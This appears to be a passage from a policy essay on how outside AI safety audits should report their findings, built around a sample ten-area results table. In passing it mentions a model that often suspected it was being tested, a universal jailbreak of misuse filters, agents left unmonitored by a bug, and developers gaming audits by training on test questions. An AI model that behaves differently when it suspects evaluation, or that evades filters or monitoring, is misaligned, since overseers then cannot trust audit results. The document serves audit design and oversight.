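The first page gives the facts that apply to the whole audit. The audit covered the developer's flagship model and two internal models, but not a preview that some business partners were using. The developer paid a fixed fee in advance. It granted 28 of the team's 31 important requests and refused the other three, all of which appear in a log. It also had two passages removed, but neither affected a conclusion, according to the redaction statement. The findings expire when the developer releases a new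 model or changes its filters.

| | Safety area | Result | Person-days | Basis or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological and chemical misuse | Clean | 60 | Two specialists tested versions that don't refuse; no planted problems |
| 2 | Cyber misuse | Inconclusive | 50 | The model completed no attack, but was still improving when the budget ran out |
| 3 | Misuse safeguards | Problem found | 40 | First universal jailbreak after 11 hours; the developer has changed the filters, and the team has not retested them |
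| 4 | Model behaviour | Clean | 80 | The team found 14 of 20 planted flaws; the model often suspected a test |
| 5 | Autonomous AI research | Not examined | 0 | The team ran out of time |
| 6 | Internal use and monitoring | Not examined | 0 | The developer refused access to logs, citing staff privacy; it offered an attestation |
| 7 | Security | Not examined | 0 | The developer left it out of the agreed scope; another firm tests it, but the team has not seen the results |
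| 8 | Effects on users | Not examined | 0 | The team had no suitable specialist |
| 9 | Computing power and training runs | Inconclusive | 20 | Records explained 85% of the computing power; the developer refused to provide the rest |
| 10 | Governance and incident response | Clean | 30 | The team drew 60 of 400 decisions at random, and all followed the rules |

The developer could truthfully announce that an outside team spent 300 person-days on the audit and found a serious problem in only one area. A reader with the table can see that the team examined six of the ten areas and found three clean. If those three results are correct, between three and nine areas are free of serious problems.

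The three clean results also differ in strength. For model behaviour, readers get a measured detection probability, though the model's suspicion of tests makes that figure less reliable. For governance, they can infer that few decisions are likely to have broken the rules. For biological and chemical misuse, they have to trust the specialists' judgement, so this would be a good area to plant problems in next time.

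The label should appear with the reason. In row 6, the reason shows that the developer refused access, which is more worrying than the lack of time in row 5.

### Secrets, gaming, cost and box-ticking

Most of the table wouldn't reveal secrets, although developers may object that reports like this do. An entry such as "not examined: the team ran out of time" is of no use to a competitor or a thief. The evidence behind a finding can be much more sensitive. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar solution for hazardous details about biology and chemistry, in which the developer leaves them out, shows them to an independent third party, and publishes a statement from that party.

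Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. An auditor can also wait until a problem is fixed before publishing. After METR found a bug that had left some agents' work unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. These arrangements protect most secrets, but the public has to trust someone else's account of whatever remains hidden.

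Charnock and colleagues warn that reporting only that a review took place, without its findings, could create a false sense of security. They recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

A second objection is that disclosure helps developers game the audit, because a company that knows the test questions can train its models to answer them. Auditors can publish the areas and methods but not the questions. ISED recommends withholding a large part of any test set, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. They also suggest hiding distinctive marker text among the questions, which can later reveal whether a model has trained on them.

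A developer could also neglect any area that isn't on the list. Letting auditors add areas, take random samples and visit unannounced reduces the temptation to do so. Planted problems should change from one audit to the next, or auditors will learn to look for the previous ones.

This reporting should add little work, because the labels, the reasons and the request log come mostly from notes that a competent team keeps anyway, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. Small evaluators can still reasonably object to the time it takes. SecureBio had only four days with Astra and could not have spent one of them filling in forms. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on advice from France's AI evaluation institute to start with light tests, to find out quickly whether deeper work is worthwhile, and to make the limitations clear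 in the report.

Planted problems and second teams are expensive. A second team could roughly double the cost of an audit, so it makes sense to reserve these methods for the one or two areas where a mistaken clean result would do the most harm. The international guide doesn't specify what evaluators with few resources should do first. They could reasonably start by labeling areas "not examined" where that applies and giving the reason, which takes one sentence and prevents the worst misreadings.

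The last objection is that templates turn audits into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can produce procedures that miss the risks, while loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion. ISED likewise cautions that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming, and AISI lists the flexibility of report templates as an open question.

The critics are right about forms that only describe the work. Both STREAM and the audit-card scores measure the quality of the reporting, so readers should not treat them as grades of the audit. For example, a report gets full marks for review on an audit card if it states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. That disclosure is still useful because readers learn about the weakness.

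Planted problems make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one, because a team that examines an area only superficially will miss them. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body that could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors labelled the same area differently, the body could investigate why, and could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor whose clean results repeatedly turned out to be wrong.
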